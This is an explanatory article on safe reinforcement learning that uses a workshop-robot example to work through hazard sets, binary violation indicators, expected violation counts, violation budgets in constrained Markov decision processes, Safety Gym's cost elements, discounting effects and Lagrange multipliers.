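# Hazard sets in reinforcement learning: binary violation indicators and the expected number of violations

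## What is a hazard set, and what does the binary indicator record?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. A bad trial is harmless in a simulator but can injure someone on a factory floor or a road, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to make such trials rare or rule them out. They first have to define what counts as unsafe, and many do this by classifying some of the situations the agent can be in as hazardous. These situations form the hazard set. A binary indicator records a 1 for every moment the agent spends in the hazard set and a 0 for every other moment. Researchers then train the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the total number of 1s low on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations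 in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among seven common ways to express a safety requirement and think it well suited to robots that work in dangerous places such as disaster sites.

### A robot with two routes

A wheeled robot has to carry a part across a workshop to a shelf. People work at a machine in the middle of the floor, and the designer has drawn a zone around it that the robot should keep out of. The robot can take a short route through the zone or a longer one around it.

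The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position. At each time step the agent picks an *action*, here a move to a neighbouring spot on the floor, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance (a wheel may slip). A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions: for each state it gives the probability of each action. An *episode* is one complete run, here one delivery. At each step the agent also receives a *reward*, a number the designer assigns to states and actions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for reaching the shelf. The short route takes ten steps, so its return is 10, and the long route takes fourteen, so its return is 6. Three of the ten steps on the short route fall inside the zone.

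A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *task* is one such problem with its own reward function. Sending the robot to a different shelf creates a new task because the reward changes, even though the floor, the zone and the robot's wheels stay the same. The tasks in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) likewise differ only in their reward.

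### The set, the indicator and the sum

Grbic and Risi, who train a second neural network to override an agent's risky actions, define the *hazard set*, $S_h$, as the subset of all states $S$ that the agent should never enter, or should enter as seldom as possible. Their examples include a wall, since a collision damages the robot, and the pavement and oncoming lane for a self-driving car. A car on the pavement has not necessarily hit anybody, but Grbic and Risi note that it exposes other people to a greater risk. Entering the hazard set therefore makes harm more likely but need not cause any. The workshop robot could cross its zone a hundred times without touching anyone, and each crossing would be recorded in the same way.

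The *hazard indicator* makes that record:

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in S_h \\ 0 & \text{if } s \notin S_h \end{cases}$$

Grbic and Risi give the range of $h$ as $[0,1]$, which normally means every number from 0 to 1. But they call $h$ binary and describe only the two end values, so they mean $\{0,1\}$. A *violation* is one time step in the hazard set. On the short route the indicator runs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which makes three violations, even though the agent enters the hazard set only once. On the long route the indicator stays at 0.

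Because policies and environments involve chance, the number of violations can vary from one episode to the next, and Grbic and Risi take the average. The *expected violation return* is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} h(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_0$ is the first state of the episode, $s_T$ the last, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over episodes. A policy that always takes the short route has $V = 3$, and one that always takes the long route has $V = 0$. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery, $V$ is 1.5 and the average return is 8. The *violation probability*, the chance that an episode contains at least one violation, is a different quantity. For the coin-tossing robot it is one half.

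In one variant, later violations weigh less. Wachi and colleagues multiply the indicator at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If the first step is step 0, the three violations on the short route occur at steps 4, 5 and 6, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ they add up to about 1.78. They would add up to less if the zone were nearer the shelf. Discounting is convenient for the mathematics of learning, but it is hard to see why a violation near the end of a delivery should matter less to the people at the machine. The undiscounted sum is easier to interpret because it is the number of violations.

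To avoid the zone, an agent has to react before entering it. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, therefore define the *hazard neighbourhood* as the set of states from which some available sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading into the hazard set. The workshop robot can reach the zone from anywhere on the floor, so the neighbourhood, taken literally, includes the whole floor. The definition is useful for steering only with a limit on the number of steps, which Grbic and Risi do not include.

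### Where the formulation comes from

The hazard-set approach combines two older ideas. Some states are bad whatever reward the agent earns in them, and a controller can optimise one quantity while keeping others within limits.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use a set of *error states*, following a definition of risk that Geibel proposed in 2001. Their example is a chemical plant that explodes if temperature or pressure exceeds some threshold. Entering an error state ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1, so the costs in an episode sum to either 0 or 1, and the expected sum equals the probability of ending in an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki look for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a threshold the user sets. Unlike in this early version, the expected sum and the violation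 probability can differ when the agent can enter a hazard and carry on, as the workshop robot does.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei cite Hans and colleagues for a definition in which humans label states as safe or unsafe and an agent is safe if it never enters an unsafe one. But in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues define their categories by reward, without human labels. They wanted an agent to explore the controls of a gas turbine without wrecking it. They call a transition from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. It is *critical* if some policy can guarantee this but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state, and it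 is *safe* otherwise. In their simulated turbine, more fuel brings more power but also a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. Many states with a good current reward are supercritical because the humming can no longer be stopped in time.

Safety Gym keeps the sharp line that Hans and colleagues drew between acceptable and unacceptable. They allowed no fatal transitions and identified danger from the reward, whereas later authors allow a budget of violations and use a separate signal for danger.

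The budget comes from the second idea. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studies a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that minimises one cost while inequality constraints hold the others down. Nothing in this framework is specific to danger. In the notation of Ray and colleagues, a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is the problem

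$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ its expected return, $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are cost functions separate from the reward, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected sum of the $i$-th cost, and $d_i$ is a limit that a human picks. Put the hazard indicator in place of a single cost, and the constraint becomes $V \le d$. The number $d$ is then the *violation budget*. With a budget of 0 the workshop robot has to take the long route every time. With a budget of 3 it may do as it likes.

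The combination is still in use. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and aerial robots, gives two basic examples of a safety constraint. One limits the expected discounted sum of costs, and the other requires the agent to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with at least a given probability.

### Safety Gym and its five unsafe elements

Ray and colleagues proposed the CMDP as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot moves around a cluttered floor and tries to complete a task. The robot can be Point, which moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs with three controls in each. The task can be to reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press whichever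 of several buttons is lit (Button), or push a box to a goal (Push). Every pairing of robot and task has three levels, with nothing unsafe at level 0, some unsafe elements at level 1, and many at level 2. In the Goal task of Safety-Gymnasium, a successor suite, level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, and level 2 has ten of each, according to the documentation page *Goal*. Safety Gym randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path.

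Five kinds of element can produce a cost. By default, an element's cost is 1 if the agent has just interacted with it unsafely and 0 otherwise.

| Element | What it is | What produces a cost of 1 | What the state must contain to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor, no physical obstacle | The robot is inside the circle | Positions of robot and circle |
| Vase | A small block that stands for a fragile object | The robot touches or moves it | Contact, and the vase's position and speed |
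| Pillar | A rigid, immovable barrier | The robot touches it | Contact |
| Button | A button that is not the current goal | The robot presses it | Contact, and which button is the goal |
| Gremlin | A moving object | The robot touches it | Contact |

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of element that the user has chosen to constrain, and one aggregate cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues use an aggregate that is 1 if anything unsafe happened in the time step, so a robot that hits a pillar and a gremlin at the same time adds 1 to the sum, not 2. The user chooses which elements belong to the hazard set by editing the environment's configuration. An example in Safety Gym's instructions sets up a room with four hazards and four vases but constrains only the hazards, so the robot can knock the vases about without incurring a cost.

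Only the first row of the table fits the definition of a hazard set directly. Whether the robot is inside a circle on the floor depends on the robot's position. Touching a vase is an event that also depends on where the vase is, so no set of states can represent it if the state contains only the robot's position. ALF, a software library that wraps Safety Gym, lists separate cost signals for vase contact, displacement and velocity. According to a comment in its code, the environment reports such a signal only when the corresponding event occurs.

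Events can also be represented as sets of states if the state description is rich enough. For example, if the state includes the position and speed of every object and whether the robot is touching any of them, "in contact with a vase" is a set of states. If an event leaves no physical trace, the designer can add a digit to the state that is 1 when the latest step included the event, and define the hazard set as all states in which that digit is 1. Any event can be represented this way, so the formulation loses no generality. However, the hazard set no longer corresponds to an area of the floor, and the designer has to choose among several sets that sound alike. Suppose the robot nudges a vase out of place at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode, the length that Grbic and Risi use. If the hazard set contains the states in which the robot touches a vase, the nudge counts as one violation. If it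 contains the states in which a vase is out of place, the same nudge counts as about 900 violations, because the vase stays out of place for the rest of the episode.

Grbic and Risi steer clear of all this by using only the circles.

### Why keep the safety signal apart from the reward?

A designer could instead omit the indicator and subtract points from the reward whenever the robot is in the zone. Grbic and Risi (2020) did this, with a penalty of 10 for each step in a no-go area. Ray and colleagues argue that the reward and the indicator should stay separate. They start from engineering practice, where safety engineers identify hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and constrain the system to avoid them.

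They mainly argue that a designer who sets a penalty can't know in advance how often the trained agent will incur it. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing at all. The designer can easily calculate the right penalty when there are two routes with fixed rewards, but with a four-legged robot in a randomly furnished room, the designer has to train the agent and see. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the release, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the car earns enough per trip, reckless driving is worth the fines. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Geibel and Wysotzki had similarly objected that large negative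 rewards leave the size of the risk unknown. They also raised a moral objection. The return of a chemical plant is its yield, and it seems wrong to count an explosion that kills people as part of the same total.

A fixed penalty also concerns only the final policy. Suppose the workshop robot takes the short route 200 times before it settles on the long one. The final policy has $V = 0$, but the people at the machine have already been exposed to 600 *training violations*, which are violations the agent commits while it is still learning. Ray and colleagues want the requirement to hold during training as well, so they also score algorithms by the cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that writing the requirement as a constraint does not by itself ensure this. The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but an algorithm still has to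 find one without passing through many unacceptable ones.

They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward function for assembling one product is of little use in learning to assemble another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies to both jobs. If so, an agent could learn what to avoid once and keep that knowledge when its task changes.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a badly written one will miss dangers just as a badly written reward does. On this objection, constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements with the same techniques they use for rewards. That is true, but it shows only that constraints are compatible with a solution to this problem. They also make the stronger conjecture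 that "don'ts" are easier to learn and to carry over than "dos", but their benchmark was not built to test it.

Their last argument explains why they prefer a constraint even to a method that keeps several objectives separate and balances them. More reward is always better, but a safety requirement, they say, generally has a saturation point, where the system satisfies the requirement and further reductions no longer make it usefully safer. The budget $d$ marks that point. This fits some hazards well. If the zone in the workshop were a patch of rough floor that wears down the tyres, the owner might be content with one crossing a week and gain nothing worthwhile from fewer. It fits people at a machine much less well, because the only natural saturation point there is zero, and setting any positive budget means deciding how much danger to them is acceptable.

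### What the definitions assume

Using $S_h$, $h$ and $V$ involves three assumptions. The first is that hazards are binary, so a robot that clips the edge of the zone and one that brushes past someone's back both get a 1. The second is that violations add up and their expected sum is what should be limited, so one delivery with three violations counts as much as three deliveries with one violation each. The third, which Grbic and Risi make explicitly, is that when the agent has more than one task, all its tasks share one hazard set. This would fail in the workshop if someone sent the robot to bring a spare part to the machine itself.

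## What does the expected number of violations measure, and what does it hide?

The expected violation return $V$ merges two quantities: how many episodes contain a violation, and how many violations those episodes contain. Let $N$ be the number of violations in an episode and $p$ the violation probability, the chance that $N$ is at least 1. Episodes without violations add nothing to the average, so

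$$V = \mathbb{E}[N] = p \cdot m, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1],$$

where $m$ is the average number of violations in the episodes that have any. The workshop robot that tosses a coin before each delivery has $p = 0.5$ and $m = 3$, which gives $V = 1.5$. A robot that enters the zone on three deliveries out of four but gets through it in two steps also has $V = 1.5$.

### Bounds on the violation probability

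If an episode has $n$ states and contains any violations, it contains at least 1 and at most $n$. So $m$ lies between 1 and $n$, and dividing $V$ by $m$ gives

$$\frac{V}{n} \le p \le V.$$

If episodes vary in length, $n$ is the length of the longest. The violation probability equals the upper bound when no episode has more than one violation, and the lower bound when every episode with a violation stays in the hazard set throughout. The upper bound is useless when $V$ is above 1, since no probability exceeds 1.

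Wachi and colleagues note that a limit on $p$ is hard to impose directly, and that researchers in control theory have used the upper bound to replace it with a limit on $V$. To keep the violation probability at or below 0.01, a designer can set the violation budget to 0.01, which in 100-step episodes allows one violation per 10,000 steps on average. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can have a violation probability of 0.01 and still exceed this budget. The lower bound gives only a weak guarantee. It implies that a policy with $p \le 0.01$ spends at most 1 per cent of its time in the hazard set on average, but *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for safety over a whole episode.

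Two policies with $V = 1$ in 100-step episodes show how far apart the bounds can be. The steady policy commits exactly one violation in every episode. The erratic policy spends all 100 steps in the hazard set in one episode out of 100 and has no violations in the other 99. The violation probability is 1 for the steady policy and 0.01 for the erratic one. Over 10,000 episodes, each policy commits about 10,000 violations, but the erratic policy's violations all occur in about 100 episodes.

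Which policy is more dangerous depends on how violations cause harm. If every violation carries the same chance of an injury, the expected number of injuries is that chance times $V$, and the two policies are equally dangerous. If the first violation wrecks the robot, the steady policy wrecks a robot in every episode and the erratic policy in one episode out of 100. If the hazard is a hot area that a motor can withstand for one step but not for a hundred, only the erratic policy burns out motors. Of these three cases, $V$ is a good measure of danger only in the first, where harm adds up step by step.

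The same ambiguity affects budgets. Under Ray and colleagues' budget of 25 violations per 1,000-step episode, a policy that uses the whole budget can have a violation probability anywhere from 0.025 to 1. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has four times the permitted cost. Chen and colleagues object that a budget can allow violations in every episode, whereas in autonomous driving even one collision is too many. Some researchers therefore constrain the violation probability or the worst episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports the share of episodes with at least one violation in its robot experiments, which estimates $p$.

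### Speed and step length

Each violation is one time step spent in the hazard set, so $V$ measures how long the agent stays there, not how badly it behaves there. If the workshop robot doubles its speed, it crosses its zone in one or two steps instead of three, and $V$ falls, even though a collision at the higher speed would do more harm. A designer who worries about speed has to include it in the state and make the hazard set depend on it.

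The count also depends on the length of a time step. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the policy for a humanoid robot picks 50 actions a second and the policy for a small drone picks 100. One second in the hazard set would therefore count as 50 violations for the humanoid and 100 for the drone. If an engineer halves the step length and the robot moves the same way, $V$ roughly doubles, while the violation probability hardly changes. A budget of 25 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of a step and of an episode.

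### Violations in a row

$V$ does not depend on when violations occur within an episode, so eight scattered violations count the same as eight in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs. The longest unbroken stay in the hazard set lasts eight steps on one path and three on the other. They consider the longer stay worse, partly because prolonged exposure does more harm than a few brief violations, and partly because an agent learns more about where the boundary lies by crossing it than by wandering far inside the hazard set.

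The *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC) measures how long violations last without a break. Each training episode's score is its longest run of violations divided by the episode's length. The highest score is taken from each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates. Training is then split into thirds, and the EMCC for each third is the average of the highest tenth of these batch scores. An EMCC of 0.5 means that in the worst tenth of batches, the longest unbroken run in the hazard set averaged half an episode.

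Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms, with three random seeds each, on Circle2D, a small simulated environment. The hazard set is a disc, the reward rises towards its centre, episodes last at most 50 steps, and the budget is 5 violations per episode. In the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC each committed violations in 11 per cent of all training steps. CPO is designed to satisfy the constraint at every update, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. In the last third of training, the EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which corresponds to unbroken stays in the disc of about 10 and 25 steps. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's finished policies averaged 8.28 violations per episode, well over the budget, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01.

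They report a similar reversal on PointCircle, a task from Safety-Gymnasium. TRPO-Lagrangian committed violations in 17 per cent of training steps and had an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third. SAC-Lagrangian committed them in 33 per cent of steps but had an EMCC of 0.21. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian one, and the highest of 20 values tends to exceed a single value even if the two agents behave identically. The comparison on Circle2D is more convincing. CPO collected ten episodes per batch to WCSAC's one, which would tend to raise its EMCC, yet its EMCC was lower.

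Dividing by episode length corrects for a separate distortion in $V$. When episodes can end early, an agent may have few violations per episode simply because its episodes are short. Eckel and colleagues found this with a simulated hopping robot. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had fewer violations per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76). They call the difference substantial, but that seems too strong given only three seeds and unequal batches.

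A low EMCC doesn't mean that an agent is safe. In the three versions of Circle2D where agents can enter the disc, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values in the last third of training, between 0.18 and 0.22, because its agents drove straight through the disc along the shortest path. Its finished policies averaged at least nine violations per episode against a budget of five. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the EMCC alongside the total cost. The EMCC ranking is also wrong for hazards where the harm occurs on entry, as when a robot knocks into somebody, because eight separate entries are then worse than one stay of eight steps.

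### What discounting does to late violations

Discounting gives later violations less weight, and in long episodes the effect is large. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Eckel and colleagues used throughout, a violation at step 500 counts as $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. An agent could spend the entire second half of a 1,000-step episode in the hazard set and add only about 0.65 to the discounted sum, less than a single violation at step 0. An agent that learns from discounted sums can therefore lower them by delaying violations, without reducing their number.

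Researchers may not notice this from the training objective because they often report a different quantity. In the implementations that *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* examines, the learned estimates of future cost use discounted sums, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals.

Discounting also breaks the upper bound on the violation probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that multiplying the discounted sum by $\gamma^{-T}$, where $T$ is the last step, restores the bound. With a discount factor of 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 for an episode of 100 states and about 23,000 for 1,000 states. In the longer episode, even a discounted sum of 0.001 would give a bound above 1, which doesn't constrain the violation probability. The paper's experiments still use a discount factor below 1 because it worked better in practice. A designer who needs the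 guarantee can tighten the constraint, but the policy will then be more cautious.

In practice, the incentive to delay violations is weaker than these figures suggest. Many implementations leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ and so treat every step the agent visits as a new starting point. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists this shortcut among the sources of bias in its own experiments. With the shortcut, at step 499 a violation on the next step has a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.0066. The agent can still gain by delaying violations, because one that is 100 steps away has a weight of only 0.37.

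### Violations during training

$V$ describes one fixed policy, but the policy changes throughout training. If the agent uses policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ in its $K$ training episodes, the expected number of training violations is

$$V(\pi_1) + V(\pi_2) + \dots + V(\pi_K),$$

and the $V$ of the finished policy gives no indication of the size of this sum. Ray and colleagues therefore compute their cost rate, the average cost per training step, from everything the agent does in training and not just from separate test episodes. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the budget.

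An algorithm can reduce violations by the finished policy much more than it reduces violations during training. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard algorithm without a constraint, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for costs that adjusts itself during training. On average over the 18 constrained environments in Safety Gym, the finished PPO-Lagrangian policies exceeded the budget by 2.6 per cent as much as the PPO policies did, but PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5 per cent of PPO's. Some of the violations during training were within the budget, but someone standing in the robot's way would have been exposed to all of them.

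Ray and colleagues call their choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. A rate is easier to interpret than a total, and it makes training runs of different lengths comparable. The rate also includes every cost, not just the part above the budget, which they think is right because equal sums of costs usually involve equal risk.

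"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the unstable run is clearly worse, and that a much longer run can average away bad behaviour early on. Suppose an agent trains for 10 million steps, as the wheeled robots in Safety Gym did, and commits violations in a quarter of the first million steps and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.025, exactly on target, even though its first 1,000 episodes averaged 250 violations each, ten times the budget. If it trains for another 10 million steps without violations, the rate falls to 0.0125, but the total is still 250,000. The total matters more than the rate to the people exposed to the robot, so it makes sense to report both.

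A violation count also depends on when counting starts. Grbic and Risi compare algorithms by their violations while learning a new task, but they first use 64,500 trajectories in a field of 24 hazards to train the network that overrides risky actions. They don't count violations from this earlier stage because they assume it takes place where mistakes are acceptable, such as in a simulator. This is reasonable for a robot with a good simulator, but otherwise the total should include the earlier violations.

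### Can safe steps make up for unsafe ones?

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, criticise measures in which they can. They give each state a cost between 0 and 1 and call it unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and an agent passes through three states with costs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. If one adds up the signed differences from the threshold, the result is $0.4 - 0.3 - 0.3 = -0.2$, and the episode looks acceptable despite the dangerous first state. Xiong and colleagues set the negative differences to zero before adding. Their *step-wise violation* over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is

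$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \max\{c(s_t^k) - \tau,\, 0\},$$

where $s_t^k$ is the state at step $t$ of episode $k$. In the example it equals 0.4. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also adds up violations without cancellation, but assumes that every state offers at least one safe action. Xiong and colleagues drop this assumption, since a car that is going too fast may have no safe action left.

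With the hazard indicator as the cost and a threshold of 0, the step-wise violation is the number of training violations. Xiong and colleagues prove an upper bound on this number for their learning algorithm in environments with a finite number of states. In general the bound grows with the square root of the total number of steps, so training for four times as many steps at most roughly doubles it. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the bound stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. A binary hazard has the widest possible margin, which is an advantage of using a yes-or-no indicator. But one term in the bound is the square of the number of states, times the number of actions, times the square of the episode length. For a floor with 100 positions, four moves and 14 steps per delivery, that term alone is about 7.8 million, so the bound is useful for judging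 how violations grow but not for estimating how many to expect.

Because the hazard indicator is never negative, a safe step cannot reduce $V$. But a constraint on $V$ still lets safe steps offset violations through the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes this explicit with a signed cost. In an episode with $n$ states and a permitted violation probability of $\delta$, a safe step has cost $-\delta/n$, an unsafe step has cost $1 - \delta/n$, and the expected sum must not exceed 0. Without discounting, this is equivalent to $V \le \delta$. The same rewriting works for any budget $d$. With the 25 violations per 1,000 steps that Ray and colleagues permit, a safe step would have cost $-0.025$ and a violation $0.975$, so 39 safe steps offset one violation.

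## Why can violations be traded against reward?

The most direct way to discourage violations is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each one. This amount is the *penalty weight*, $H$. The agent then maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - H\,V(\pi),$$

which is its expected return minus $H$ times its expected violation return. For the workshop robot, the short route earns 10 points with three violations and the long route earns 6 points with none. The agent takes the short route whenever $10 - 3H$ exceeds 6, that is, whenever $H$ is below 4/3. If $H$ is 1, the short route is still worth 7 points and the robot drives through the zone. If $H$ is 2, the short route is worth only 4 points and the robot goes round.

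### A fixed penalty sets a price

The threshold of 4/3 is the reward the robot gains per violation, since the short route brings four extra points for three violations. An agent with a fixed penalty weight compares any two policies in this way. It prefers the riskier one whenever

$$\frac{J_r(\text{riskier}) - J_r(\text{safer})}{V(\text{riskier}) - V(\text{safer})} > H.$$

So $H$ is the amount subtracted for each violation, and a large enough gain in reward outweighs it. Suppose the designer doubles every reward but changes nothing about the zone or the people in it. The routes now earn 20 and 12 points, and the threshold doubles to 8/3. A penalty weight of 2 used to keep the robot out of the zone, but now the robot enters because $20 - 6 = 14$ is more than 12.

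The threshold also depends on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as the bonus for reaching the shelf. Raising that bonus from 20 to 40 doesn't change the threshold for a single delivery, because the robot collects the bonus on either route. But suppose an episode is a 140-step shift in which the robot makes one delivery after another. On the short route it makes 14 deliveries, earns 140 points and commits 42 violations. On the long route it makes ten deliveries and earns 60 points. The threshold is 80/42, or about 1.9, so a weight of 2 is just enough to make the long route better. With the larger bonus the totals are 420 and 260 points, and the threshold rises to about 3.8. A designer who had tested the weight of 2 and later raised the bonus to speed up deliveries would get a robot that drives through the zone 14 times per shift.

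A much higher weight would have kept the robot out in all these cases, though very large penalties can make learning harder. In practice, researchers tune the weight for each problem, as Grbic and Risi did for their tasks.

Ray and colleagues point out that a designer can't derive the right weight from the desired level of safety before training. This is true even in the workshop, where the designer knows the return of each route. Every weight below 4/3 gives $V = 3$ and every weight above it gives $V = 0$, so a designer who would accept $V = 0.3$ can't work back from that number to a weight. A weight that keeps the trained robot out of the zone also doesn't protect anyone during training, because the robot learns about the penalty for crossing the zone by crossing it.

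### What does a violation budget change?

Suppose the designer sets a violation budget of $d = 0.3$, or three violations per ten deliveries on average. If $q$ is the share of episodes in which the robot takes the short route, then $V = 3q$ and the expected return is $6 + 4q$. The constraint $3q \le 0.3$ limits $q$ to 0.1. Since the return rises with $q$, the best policy uses the whole budget. It takes the short route in 10 per cent of episodes and earns 6.4 points on average.

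If the designer doubles every reward, the return doubles to 12.8, but the robot still takes the short route in 10 per cent of episodes. The main advantage of a budget over a fixed penalty is that a policy that satisfies the constraint averages at most 0.3 violations per delivery, however large the rewards become.

Within the budget, reward still determines where the violations occur. Suppose half of the deliveries go to a second shelf, where the shortcut crosses a different part of the zone and saves 9 points instead of 4, also with three violations. The best policy then takes only the second shortcut, in 20 per cent of the deliveries to that shelf. This uses up the budget of 0.3 and adds 0.9 points to the average return, whereas using the budget on the first shelf would add only 0.4. The people who work beside the second shortcut bear all the risk because that shortcut saves more points.

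### The Lagrange multiplier is the same price

Many algorithms handle the budget by turning the constraint back into a penalty, whose size they adjust during training. The *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, is this adjustable price. It multiplies the amount by which the policy exceeds the budget:

$$L(q, \lambda) = 6 + 4q - \lambda(3q - 0.3) = 6 + 0.3\lambda + (4 - 3\lambda)q.$$

The agent chooses $q$ to make $L$ as large as possible, and the algorithm chooses $\lambda \ge 0$ to make that maximum as small as possible. If $\lambda$ is below 4/3, the factor $4 - 3\lambda$ is positive, so the agent chooses $q = 1$ and $L$ equals $10 - 2.7\lambda$, which falls as $\lambda$ grows. If $\lambda$ is above 4/3, the agent chooses $q = 0$ and $L$ equals $6 + 0.3\lambda$, which rises as $\lambda$ grows. The maximum is therefore smallest at $\lambda = 4/3$, where the two lines meet and $L$ equals 6.4,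 the return of the best policy within the budget.

So the multiplier equals the threshold for the fixed penalty. A designer who fixes the penalty finds out afterwards how many violations the agent commits, while one who sets a budget chooses the number of violations and lets the algorithm find the penalty. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the budget. Raising $d$ from 0.3 to 0.6 adds $0.3 \times 4/3 = 0.4$ points to the best return.

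The equivalence has a gap, though. At a price of exactly 4/3, the penalised return is

$$6 + 4q - \tfrac{4}{3}\cdot 3q = 6$$

for every value of $q$. The agent is indifferent between the two routes and all mixtures of them. A robot that always drives through the zone, with ten times the permitted violations, does as well by this measure as the robot that does so in 10 per cent of episodes. A slightly lower price makes the short route strictly better, and a slightly higher one makes the long route strictly better. No fixed penalty singles out the 10 per cent mixture.

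### Can a single reward replace the constraint?

Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, discusses this gap in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári argues that constrained problems count against a narrow reading of the hypothesis, namely that one reward function suffices for any problem.

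He starts from the fact that an ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state and is optimal wherever the episode starts. With a constraint, neither property is guaranteed. The best policy may have to randomise, as the workshop robot does, and how much it should randomise can depend on where other episodes start. Suppose half of the robot's deliveries begin on the far side of the zone and involve no risk. The average over all deliveries is then $V = 1.5q$, where $q$ refers only to the deliveries that could cross the zone. The same budget now allows $q = 0.2$, so adding harmless deliveries lets the robot drive past the people twice as often on the risky ones.

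Szepesvári calls it "seriously flawed" to argue that someone who knew the right multiplier could use it to weight the constrained quantity, add the result to the reward, and solve an ordinary problem with one reward. An ordinary problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, and an algorithm may return that one. In the workshop, such a policy either exceeds the budget or gives up 0.4 points. He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves with equal probability, Alice can expect the same winnings whatever she does. But if she plays anything other than the equal mixture, Bob can change his strategy and beat her. Similarly, the right policy has to remain best when the multiplier can change in response to it.

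The same conclusion follows from averages, without multipliers. Under the budget, the 10 per cent mixture ranks above both the long route, which earns less, and the short route, which is not permitted. No fixed reward can reproduce this ranking, because the mixture's expected return is 0.1 times the short route's return plus 0.9 times the long route's, and this average can't exceed the higher of the two.

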